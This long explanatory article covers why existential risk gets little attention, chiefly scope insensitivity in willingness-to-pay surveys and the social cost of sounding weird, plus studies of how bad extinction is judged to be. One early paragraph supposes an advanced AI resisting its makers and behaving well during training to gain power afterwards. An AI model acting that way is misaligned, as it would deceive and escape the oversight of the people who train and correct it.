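# Scope insensitivity and weirdness as obstacles to taking existential risk seriously, and how rationalist communities have addressed them

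## Existential risk and the three judgements it requires

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The most often cited examples are all-out nuclear war, engineered viruses and advanced artificial intelligence. People who study such risks have long wondered why others pay them so little attention, and two psychological explanations are common. One is scope insensitivity, the tendency to value a problem at nearly the same amount however many individuals it affects. The other is weirdness. Many of the dangers sound like science fiction, so people doubt them, and believers hesitate to speak up. From 2006 on, writers around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and later in the effective altruism movement, proposed remedies for both. Critics inside and outside those circles have disputed the remedies ever since.

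### What counts as an existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). Car theft is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential."

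Bostrom excluded a conventional world war and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan from this definition because humanity as a whole could recover from either. The definition does cover some outcomes without mass death, such as a repressive world government so stable that nobody could ever remove it. His later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists extinction as one of four classes, alongside permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation that is flawed beyond repair, and one that starts well but later ruins itself.

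Philosophers have had trouble defining existential catastrophe precisely. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves rejects a definition based on intelligent and sentient life on Earth, because people living equally well on other planets would lose nothing essential if Earth became uninhabitable. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes, avoids this problem by referring only to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." How much that potential is worth remains open, and much of the later argument depends on the answer.

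Advanced AI is on the list because a very capable system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Such a system need not be malicious or conscious. It could achieve almost any goal more easily with more power and resources, and could not achieve it once switched off, an argument that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) attributes to many writers. A system with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to resist its makers, and it might behave well during training to gain power afterwards. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers argue about AI risk, records the main replies, which are that people can oversee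 such systems or unplug them and that rival AIs would keep one another from dominating. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

### Expected value

The usual way to compare an unlikely disaster with a likely one is by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that some danger has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive and a 99% chance of killing nobody. The expected number of deaths is

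0.01 × 8,000,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 80,000,000.

The figure of 80 million deaths is an average over possible futures, in each of which either everybody dies or nobody does. It allows comparison with past disasters, and is larger than the Second World War's death toll of around 60 million. It also makes it possible to value policies that only reduce the risk. A policy that cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, although it would almost certainly turn out to have made no difference. By this reasoning, a danger that will probably never materialise can deserve more effort than one that is sure to. Many people find that conclusion hard to accept, or accept it and don't act on it.

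### How bad, how likely, and what it costs to say so

The calculation requires a person to judge how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. They must then judge whether to speak or act on the answer, usually in front of colleagues, friends or voters. Any one of these three judgements can be wrong even when the other two are right.

Scope insensitivity affects the judgement of how bad the outcome would be. In the best-known survey on the subject, people offered to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. If concern for people works the same way, someone can sincerely agree that extinction would kill 8 billion people and still feel about as strongly as they would about an earthquake. They would make this mistake even if the catastrophe were certain.

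Estimates of how likely the catastrophe is have a different weakness, the absurdity heuristic, which is the tendency to judge a claim improbable because it is unfamiliar. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter for a book published in 2008, recounts that Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" when the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a fission chain reaction could make nuclear weapons possible. Bostrom suspected that there is also a "good-story bias": people absorb their sense of what is realistic from films and novels, so they may overrate the likelihood of an invasion of robot warriors and underrate that of a sudden extinction with no heroes in it. Machine uprisings are among the most familiar plots, so this bias could raise estimates of the risk from AI as easily as the absurdity heuristic could lower them.

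Bostrom treats the probability of an existential disaster as the degree of belief that the evidence supports. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because nobody could rule it out with the knowledge then available. People can also examine the same evidence and reach very different numbers. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and added that even 1% would deserve very serious attention. In 2013 he reported that people who had studied the matter typically gave 10–20% for the century, but conceded that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement.

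Someone can be right about both the stakes and the odds and still keep quiet. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few people were better placed to speak, yet the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the statement was kept very short to overcome this obstacle. Some effective altruists describe the difficulty as a limited budget of "weirdness points", because a speaker can voice only so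 many strange views before listeners stop taking them seriously.

These failures look alike from the outside. A health official who never mentions engineered pandemics may think of one as a bad flu season, may think nobody could build the virus, or may consider it both possible and terrible but expect her colleagues to laugh. Casualty figures would help only if she underrates the harm, and laboratory evidence only if she underrates the chance. If she fears ridicule, it would help more for a respected colleague to speak first. Outsiders who hear no specialist raise the subject will reasonably conclude that there is little to worry about, so fear of ridicule also lowers other people's estimates of the probability.

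### Bias and the standard behind it

Calling any of this a bias implies that people ought to judge differently. In *Bias*, a philosophical study of the concept, Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin departs from the even odds of a fair one, and a biased referee departs from impartiality. An experiment can show what people do, but whether they should have done something else depends on the standard, which people sometimes dispute.

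The obvious standard for judgements of probability is truth. Yudkowsky adopted it in *What's a Bias?*, which describes cognitive biases as obstacles to truth that arise from "the shape of our own mental machinery" and not from a lack of information or computing power. But in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a reviewer of Kelly's book doubts that truth is the right norm. People who once believed that the sun goes round the Earth were wrong, but the reviewer doesn't consider them biased, because they fitted their beliefs to the evidence they had. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is remote because they have never heard a good argument for it could likewise be wrong without being biased.

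A small dispute from 2009 shows how hard it can be to agree on a standard, and how an experiment can sometimes help. In a New York lecture on biases and giant risks, Yudkowsky discussed the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more likely when it contains more details, although added detail can only lower its probability. A sceptical reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) called the example ridiculous because "plausible" does not mean "probable". On that view, the experimental subjects were correctly answering a different question.

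Yudkowsky's chapter describes an earlier version, run by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that leaves less room for this defence. Subjects chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it turned up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with a green in front. Anyone who wins with the longer sequence would also have won with the shorter one, so the longer can never be the better bet. Yet 65% of 125 students chose it, presumably because it contains more green and so seems more typical of the die. Because the students were betting for money, the meaning of "probable" hardly matters, and their choice was a mistake by their own standards.

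No such bet can settle how bad extinction would be. The standard there is a moral theory, and Bostrom is open about which one he uses. He assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person exists yet. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and a normal life lasts about a century, then

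10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. A reader who thinks that nobody owes anything to people who may never be born can reject this figure without making an arithmetic error or being insensitive to scope. That reader still has to count the 8 billion people alive today, so the accusation of scope insensitivity is better justified when it concerns the living than when it concerns the whole future.

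People who stay silent about existential risk in front of others may not be biased. If a junior researcher expects ridicule and would in fact receive it, she has judged her situation correctly. In her case, her listeners' reaction needs to change.

Yudkowsky also warned that a person who has learned a list of psychological errors can find one in any uncomfortable argument. He advised refuting an opponent's factual errors before mentioning their psychology, because "if there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" The warning applies both to believers who attribute every doubt to the absurdity heuristic and to sceptics who attribute every warning to too much science fiction.

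### The rationalist community and its interest in bias

The rationalist community, which took up these ideas most energetically, grew up around two blogs. The first, Overcoming Bias, began in November 2006 as a group blog on how to bring beliefs closer to reality. According to its *About* page, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. The *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Bostrom among the early contributors, and his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored the blog. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, with his daily essays, known as the Sequences, as its initial content. According to LessWrong's own short history, activity declined so far in 2015 and 2016 that some declared the site dead, before a new team relaunched it in 2017.

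Effective altruism is a separate movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It shares many members with the rationalists, and also their habit of reasoning in expected values. A large part of the movement is concerned with poverty and disease rather than extinction.

The interest in AI came before the blogs. Yudkowsky's employer, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. From about 2001 he argued about AI on a mailing list, where, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he was often exasperated that people could not reason in ways he found obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. He returned to AI safety research, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the necessary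 reasoning skills first. His 2009 essay *Rationality* gave a reason that applied to supporters as much as researchers. He argued that some causes need unusually clear thinking before anyone will back them, that his institute was an extreme case, and that "the human brain can't grasp large stakes."

Yudkowsky's further reason concerned experts. When he circulated drafts of two book chapters in June 2006, one on bias and one on AI, he advised people in *Two draft papers* (2006) to read the one on bias first. Humanity has no past extinctions to learn from, so estimates have to rest on judgement, and neither expertise in physics or AI nor high stakes protect a specialist's judgement from ordinary errors. Yudkowsky cited a wider finding that incentives do not remove biases, including an experiment in China that offered subjects the equivalent of three months' salary. He argued that people make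 these mistakes because they do not know how to do better, and that they would make them just as readily with the survival of humankind at stake.

The theory was convenient for Yudkowsky, whose institute had struggled to win support, because it attributed other people's indifference to faults in their thinking. The evidence for it was also indirect. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, there were no experiments in 2006 on how people think about existential risk, so he drew on general cognitive psychology, including studies of birds, dice and drinking water.

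## The oil-pond bird survey and the valuing of many lives

The bird survey that writers on existential risk often cite began as research for an oil company. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The same year, a federal appeals court ruled that polluters could owe damages for lost nonuse values, meaning the value people place on birds or coastlines they will never visit, if those values could be measured reliably. These things have no market price, so economists value them by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people their willingness to pay, the most money they say they would give up for a stated benefit. Exxon expected the authorities to use such an estimate against it, and hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to find out whether the method worked.

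### The Atlanta survey

For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues questioned 1,205 shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta. The shoppers read about waterfowl that migrate through the central United States and die after landing in open ponds of waste oil. A federal rule, invented for the survey, would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and companies would pass on the cost to consumers. Each shopper received one of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in the number of birds the nets would save. The shoppers then wrote down the most that their household "would agree to pay each year in higher prices".

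| Birds saved per year | Share of the 8.5 million birds on the route, as described to shoppers | Usable answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The economists had discarded the answers of the other 350 shoppers. Of these, 206 gave no number and 95 wrote zero in protest, for example because they thought the oil companies should pay. Another 18 offered implausibly large sums, mostly more than a quarter of their income, and the economists used a statistical procedure to identify the remaining 31 as outliers.

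The remaining answers still ranged from nothing to $1,550, so small differences between the means are weak evidence. The $8 gap between the smallest and largest programmes has a standard error of about $15, so it is compatible with no increase or with one of nearly $40. It is far too small for proportional concern, since someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds and valued every further bird equally would pay $8,000 for 200,000.

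The result was convenient for Exxon, and team members remember the company's role a little differently. Kevin Boyle wrote in 2010 that they had chosen their questions without any pressure or guidance. William Desvousges, who led the work, recalled that Exxon had circulated a list of research ideas and that the team's proposal responded to several of them. He also recalled expecting the survey to pass the test easily, so the numbers surprised him.

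Desvousges and colleagues argued that contingent valuation surveys were too unreliable to decide how much a polluter should pay. They made no claim about the human capacity for compassion, and conceded that their study did not determine why the method had failed. A government panel took the point seriously enough to recommend in 1993 that such surveys pass a "scope test", in which people asked about a larger benefit must offer more than a separate group asked about a smaller one.

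### Measuring the response

Scope elasticity makes it possible to compare surveys about different things. It is the percentage rise in willingness to pay for each one per cent rise in quantity, so 1 means a proportional response and 0 means no response. For two groups, it is the logarithm of the ratio of their offers divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the quantities. For the smallest and largest bird programmes, that gives

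ln(88 ÷ 80) ÷ ln(200,000 ÷ 2,000) = 0.095 ÷ 4.605 ≈ 0.02.

Given the spread of the answers, the true figure could be as high as about 0.1.

Other surveys have found a stronger response to scale. The economists Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk from chlorinated drinking water. According to Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity*, offers rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, when the risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. These figures give an elasticity of 0.22.

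The essay also reports that residents of four western states would pay "only 28% more" to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. This doesn't match the means given in Carson (1997), *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, from an Exxon-funded survey on these areas by Peter Diamond and colleagues. People offered $28.54 on average to keep developers out of the Selway-Bitterroot wilderness and $78.90 to keep them out of all 57 areas, which is 176% more. Yudkowsky's source for the 28% includes a different chapter, by Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard, so the discrepancy may come from another sample or another way of handling extreme answers.

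Selway-Bitterroot is one of the largest areas and contains about a tenth of the total acreage. For a tenfold increase in acreage, Diamond's means give an elasticity of 0.44, and the 28% figure gives 0.11. If people were thinking of the number of areas rather than their size, the increase was 57-fold, and Diamond's means give an elasticity of 0.25.

| Survey | Increase in quantity | Increase in mean offer | Elasticity | Increase in offer for a thousandfold problem, at that elasticity |
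|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in oil ponds | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 | 1.15 times |
| Risk from chlorinated water | about 600 times | 4.0 times | 0.22 | about 4.5 times |
| Wilderness, by acreage | about 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 | about 21 times |

The last column is an extrapolation, and nobody knows whether elasticity stays constant over such a range, but it shows how much the choice of study matters. The bird survey suggests that people hardly distinguish a problem from one a thousand times as large, while the wilderness survey suggests that they clearly distinguish the two but undervalue the larger one by a factor of about 50, if proportional concern is the right standard.

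### Why people might offer the same amount

One explanation, called valuation by prototype, is that people value a typical bird and neglect to multiply by the number of birds. On this account, a shopper reads about the ponds and pictures one exhausted bird coated in oil, and how strongly the picture upsets her determines how much she offers to pay. She cannot picture 2,000 birds, let alone 200,000, so all three versions of the questionnaire produce much the same picture and much the same offer.

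Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed another explanation, the purchase of moral satisfaction. They suggested that people pay for the pleasant sense of having contributed, often called a warm glow. A donor can buy that feeling for $25, however many birds are at stake. Carson replied that economists do not normally ask why people want things, and that if someone would really hand over the money, the benefit is worth that much to them. This position is reasonable for a court that has to set damages, but it is less helpful for judging whether people respond sensibly to large problems, because someone who is buying a warm glow will stop paying once she feels it.

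A third possibility is that people have a fixed budget for good causes. A household that can spare $50 a year cannot give a hundred times more because a problem is a hundred times larger. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that paying proportionally would soon require him to spend his savings on swans. He preferred to ask what share he should contribute if a reasonable number of other people did the same.

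Telephone interviews by Kahneman and Knetsch show how hard these accounts are to separate. One group, asked only about better equipment and staff for rescue services, offered an average of $122.64. A second group first offered $151.60 for disaster preparedness in general, then assigned $74.65 of it to rescue. A third group first offered $135.91 for environmental services, then assigned $29.06 of it to disaster preparedness and $14.12 to rescue. People therefore offered about nine times as much for the same rescue services when asked about them first rather than last.

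Someone buying moral satisfaction would behave like this, since the first cause mentioned provides most of the satisfaction. So would someone who divides a fixed budget among more causes as she hears of them. Carson pointed out that ordinary economic theory also predicts that people will value a good less once they have paid for substitutes. He added that few respondents would have guessed that "environmental services" included preparing for disasters, so the nearly equal first offers were weak evidence that people ignore scope.

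The budget account explains why nobody offered $8,000 for 200,000 birds, but it does not explain why people asked about 2,000 birds offered as much as $80. Someone with $80 to spare and proportional concern could have offered 80 cents for 2,000 birds and $80 for 200,000. The budget account can explain the flat result only if people spend their whole allowance on whatever cause they are asked about, which is close to saying that they are insensitive to scope.

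### Carson's critique

Carson was a leading practitioner of contingent valuation, so he had a professional interest in defending it. He accepted that a survey could produce answers that were insensitive to scope, but he blamed hurried interviews, vague descriptions and poor statistics, and denied that people are generally incapable of doing better.

A few very large answers can hide a pattern in the rest. The psychologists David Schkade and John Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people, who talked through their reasoning as they answered. Mean offers for the three programmes were $84, $62 and $122, which did not differ significantly on a standard test. When Carson removed the two highest answers, the means became $54, $62 and $88, rising with the number of birds as economic theory requires. The medians rose even with those two answers included, from $25 to $30 to $50.

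The tests were often too weak to detect a response. Schkade and Payne had fewer than 31 people in each group and tested only whether the groups differed. In theory, people should offer more money for more birds, and testing for an increase takes less data than testing for any difference. Carson regressed the logarithm of each offer on the number of birds and found a significant increase. He made the same criticism of Diamond's comparison of three individual wilderness areas. Diamond's test ignored their order of size and found no significant difference (p = 0.42), while a regression on acreage found a clear effect (p = 0.01).

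The Atlanta survey's evidence of insensitivity held up better under this treatment. When Carson trimmed the most extreme tenth of the data, offers rose significantly, by about $8.50 for each additional one per cent of the bird population saved. But the trimmed means did not rise at every step, and he conceded that the survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, if a quick questionnaire in a shopping mall counts as evidence at all.

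These corrections change the result of the statistical test much more than the size of the response. In Carson's trimmed regression, the offer rises from about $48 for the smallest programme to about $64 for the largest, an elasticity of roughly 0.07. Schkade and Payne's data without the two highest answers give 0.11. Someone with either elasticity responds to the number of birds, but would still treat a problem a hundred times larger as less than twice as important.

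Carson also traced the claim about Canadian lakes to its origin. Kahneman said in 1984 that Toronto residents would pay hardly more to protect fish in every lake in Ontario than in the lakes of Muskoka, a small part of the province. He and Knetsch repeated in 1992 that the amount for all of Ontario was "only slightly higher", and textbooks repeated the claim as fact. Neither publication included a statistical test. Carson read the values off Kahneman's original graph and found that the amount for all of Ontario was about 50% higher. That difference is hard to call slight, though it may still be far too little given how many more lakes Ontario has than Muskoka.

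Carson relied mainly on the number of other studies. Diamond and the economist Jerry Hausman had written in 1994 that they knew of no comparable tests by the method's defenders. Carson listed more than 30 surveys in which separate groups offered significantly more for a larger benefit, 19 of them about things that most respondents valued without using. The surveys covered Australian conservation zones, Norwegian pollution, deaths in car accidents and the survival of sea turtles. He argued that when surveys found no such difference, the cause was mainly small samples, poor questionnaires, or telephone and mall interviews that gave people little reason to concentrate.

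Some failures also had sensible explanations. In one survey, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they did not believe every farm could be saved. A similar doubt could affect the companion to the bird survey, in which Desvousges and colleagues found that shoppers would pay no more to limit the damage from all oil spills than from small ones alone. The shoppers were told that 90% of the damage from small spills would be prevented but only 75% of the damage from large ones, so the larger programme also sounded less effective.

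Carson's list refutes the claim that people always ignore scope, but it is weaker evidence of how they respond to questions that haven't been carefully prepared. In one survey on contaminated fish, responses to a partial and a complete warning programme did not differ until the author rewrote the questionnaire more clearly. The new version may have let people express a concern for scope they already had, or it may have directed their attention to scope. Outside surveys, people mostly learn about large dangers from headlines and conversations, which are more like a mall questionnaire than a patient interview with maps and diagrams.

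### Significant and adequate responses

Carson himself stated that his tests check only whether willingness to pay rises, not whether it rises enough. His list of successes includes a 1986 drinking-water study that he wrote with Mitchell, while Yudkowsky used the same pair's work on drinking water to illustrate insensitivity. These uses are compatible because a fourfold increase in willingness to pay can be statistically clear and still seem small beside a 600-fold increase in risk.

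Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, reviewed the published scope tests to see whether the responses were large enough. They could not tell in the vast majority, because a small increase might just mean that people care less about each additional unit. They could judge only three studies and found the response inadequate in all three, including a 2009 survey by David Chapman and colleagues that had passed the usual test of significance.

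The paper recommended wider use of adding-up tests, which are meant to account for people valuing each additional unit less. Suppose one group says what it would pay to save 2,000 birds. A second group is told that those birds are already safe and says what it would pay to save another 198,000. A third says what it would pay to save all 200,000. The second group may reasonably offer little per bird, but the first two offers should add up to roughly the third. If they add up to much more, the declining value of additional birds cannot explain the difference.

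Carson had objected to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that the sums need to match only under particular assumptions about people's preferences. He doubted that these assumptions hold for the things that contingent valuation usually measures. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who conducted the 2009 survey, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that their critics had misinterpreted the survey and that the criticism was therefore invalid. If they are right, only two of the three cases remain, both more than thirty years old.

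Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-Analysis of Single-Bound Contingent Valuation*, repeated 52 comparisons between groups from 16 studies and found that the choice of statistical estimator also affected how often a difference was significant. After three decades, economists agree that a well-designed survey can usually detect some response to scope, but they have no agreed way to determine how large that response should be.

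### Human lives

Valuations of human lives are a more serious test of scope insensitivity than valuations of birds, and the results are mixed. According to Yudkowsky's essay, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene found in 1996 that a tenfold difference in the number of lives saved had no effect on valuations.

The most detailed experiments, reported in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996), instead kept the number of lives saved constant and varied the number of people in danger. Fifty-four students imagined that they were officials choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. Someone who values all lives equally should rate these two programmes the same.

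On average, the students favoured the programme for the small camp. They compared each camp's programme with an unrelated one for jobs or roads on a scale from −6 to 6, and the average rating was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. In his essay, Yudkowsky calls this "far higher support", which is too strong for a difference of 0.65 points. When asked directly, 44% of the students thought it better to save lives in the small camp, 14% chose the large one, and 42% had no preference.

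A second experiment, with 162 students, produced a much larger effect. An aircraft with water-purifying equipment could keep about 1,500 people alive in any camp. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 in small camps and 4.54 in large ones. They would send the plane to a small camp 93% of the time and to a large one 59%. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp. The researchers also considered whether fear of riots or reinfection in a large, desperate camp explained the difference. If it did, students should have been most reluctant to send the plane to large camps with almost no clean water, but they were not.

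The authors call this pattern psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. A candle that stands out in a dark room is barely noticeable in a bright one, because people perceive changes relative to what is already there. In many experiments, the perceived size of a stimulus follows a power law, perceived size = k × (actual size)^β, with β below 1. β is an elasticity in the sense used above. An earlier experiment on death tolls in wars had found a β of 0.32, so a war with ten times as many deaths would seem only about twice as large (10^0.32 ≈ 2.1).

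The same curve also explains the responses to the refugee camps. If everyone in each camp is in danger and β is 0.32, reducing the death toll from 11,000 to 6,500 feels about ten times as large as reducing it from 250,000 to 245,500, although both save 4,500 people. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, calls this incoherent because people vigorously protect a life when it is the only one at risk but lose sight of it in a larger tragedy.

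It is unclear how fundamental this numbing is. In the war experiment, β rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when people read the same losses as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, and a fixed limit of the mind should not disappear after a change of units. Christopher Olivola, in research described by the British Academy, proposes that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of. Most fatal events kill few people, so going from 5 deaths to 50 passes many of the tolls they remember, while going from 50,000 to 500,000 passes hardly any. His model predicts that people in countries used to mass deaths will respond differently from people in Britain. If he is right, people are insensitive to very large tolls partly because such tolls are rare, and nobody has experienced human extinction.

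Charities have long drawn the related lesson that people respond more to individual victims. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reported that people cared more about a victim who had already been selected, even if they learned nothing else about the person. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) tested whether telling donors about this identifiable-victim effect would correct it. Donors who were told gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell. This result would discourage anyone who hopes to correct scope insensitivity by explaining it.

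FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a catalogue of replications, records one attempt to repeat the later study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and lists it as a failure. Whether the victim was identifiable explained essentially none of the variation in their results, and the upper end of the confidence interval was only 0.3%. This failure removes much of the support for the popular idea that an appeal about one named child reliably raises more money than statistics about thousands. It does not affect the bird survey or the refugee experiments, which compare numbers of anonymous victims.

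### One number at a time

Each shopper in Atlanta saw a single number, a procedure known as separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, the same person sees two or more options side by side. The difference matters because most people have no idea whether 2,000 is a large number of birds to die in oil ponds. With nothing to compare it to, they have to respond to how bad the situation seems in general. If they see 2,000 next to 200,000, they can easily take the number into account.

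Surveys that ask each person about several quantities almost always find that people offer more money for larger ones, according to Carson. Critics reply that respondents are only trying to look consistent and would raise their offers for any larger number. Carson answered with a survey about Mono Lake in California, where people valued two successive rises in the water level highly but offered little for a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers. The respondents were clearly considering more than the size of the number.

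Comparing treatments side by side also reduced numbing about human lives. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. The students considered three diseases, each on a separate page, that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases, and their median requirement rose from 9,000 to 100,000. Those who required the same number for every disease had a median of 100. Later the students saw the three treatments together with the number of lives each would save, and only 16% ranked them by the proportion of victims cured. Most of the numbing had gone, though about a third of the students did not consistently follow either the number of lives saved or the proportion cured.

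Looking back in 2010, Boyle thought the Atlanta survey had held its subjects to a standard that shoppers never have to meet, because shoppers can compare products before choosing. His point is fair, but it does not justify how people judge disasters, because they usually encounter news reports and charity appeals one at a time.

### When a flat answer is a mistake

Each shopper gave only one answer, so none contradicted herself. Offering $80 is not irrational, whether for 2,000 birds or 200,000. The argument that shoppers made an error depends on random assignment, which made the three groups alike. A shopper in one group would therefore probably have given a similar answer in another. If she also believes that each bird matters equally, those two answers would be inconsistent.

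But she may not believe it. Someone who cares about the survival of waterfowl as a population, and not about individual ducks, could notice that even the largest programme covered about 2% of the birds and treat all three as minor. She might also have estimated what the policy would cost instead of what it was worth to her, as Desvousges and colleagues had found people often tried to do in trials. Netting the ponds would cost the same however many birds landed in them, so a shopper who reasoned this way would correctly give the same answer in all three versions. The final questionnaire stressed that the researchers wanted to know the value, but nobody can be sure that this worked.

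It is also unclear which answer is wrong. The United States had about 90 million households at the time. If each had paid the average offer, they would have spent $7.2 billion a year to save 2,000 birds, or $3.6 million per bird. For 200,000 birds, the cost would have been about $40,000 each. Both figures are absurd, the first far more so. Similar offers could reflect too little concern for large problems, as writers on existential risk usually say of scope insensitivity, but they are equally consistent with too much concern for small ones or with not taking an imaginary bill seriously. In the oil-spill survey, 34% of shoppers said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year, but only 3% offered that much when asked to name a sum themselves.

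These excuses are weaker when the subject is human lives and the respondent is an official spending public money. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues argued that the value of saving a person should not depend on how many others remain in danger. The Psychologist's report of a talk by Slovic gives two defensible standards. Every life could count equally, or very large losses could count for more than their numbers because they threaten the survival of a whole society. Both standards imply that concern should rise at least in proportion to the death toll, so neither can justify concern that grows more slowly as deaths increase. The second also implies that concern should rise faster as a disaster approaches extinction.

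The students who openly preferred to save lives in the smaller camp may reject both standards. The clearest evidence of a mistake comes from 22 other students in the experiment, who said that saving 4,500 people was equally good in either camp. They still favoured the smaller camp, against their own principle, when each camp was paired with an unrelated programme and they could not compare the two directly. With so few students, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the experiment is worth repeating with a larger sample.

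## Experiments on whether extinction is judged uniquely bad

Someone who counts lives correctly still has to decide how bad human extinction would be. A catastrophe that killed 80% of the 8 billion people alive would cause 6.4 billion deaths, and the survivors might rebuild. One that killed everyone would cause 1.6 billion more deaths and prevent all future births. How much worse that is depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not exist yet, and most members of the public seem to give them little when first asked.

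### Parfit's two differences

The question comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and near-extinction or the one between near-extinction and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he believed the second was "very much greater". Psychologists say people who agree with him find extinction "uniquely bad".

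Parfit's reason was how long civilisation could last. It is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If civilisation's whole possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. He thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would object that extinction prevents nearly all the happiness there could ever be. People who care more about science, art and justice would regret losing the highest achievements, which probably lie ahead.

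Counting only deaths gives the opposite answer to Parfit's. With today's population of about 8 billion, a war that kills 99% of people would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 1% would add only 80 million. Losing that last 1% makes the greater difference only if the lost future matters more than 7.84 billion present lives. A few more generations would include that many people, so anyone who counts future lives equally and expects the survivors to recover should agree with Parfit, while anyone who gives no weight to future people or to what they might achieve should disagree.

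Parfit had admitted a few pages earlier that he had failed to find a complete theory of what we owe to future people. He also thought that judging outcomes by total happiness leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes. He was more confident that extinction would be terrible than he was in any principle that could explain why.

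### The 2019 experiments

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) were the first to test Parfit's guess about public opinion, putting his question to several groups in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They began by asking 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad at all, and 78% said yes. On average, respondents thought reducing the risk deserved somewhat more funding than areas such as education and health care. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction (r = 0.51). They were close to neutral on whether a happy person coming into existence improves the world, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

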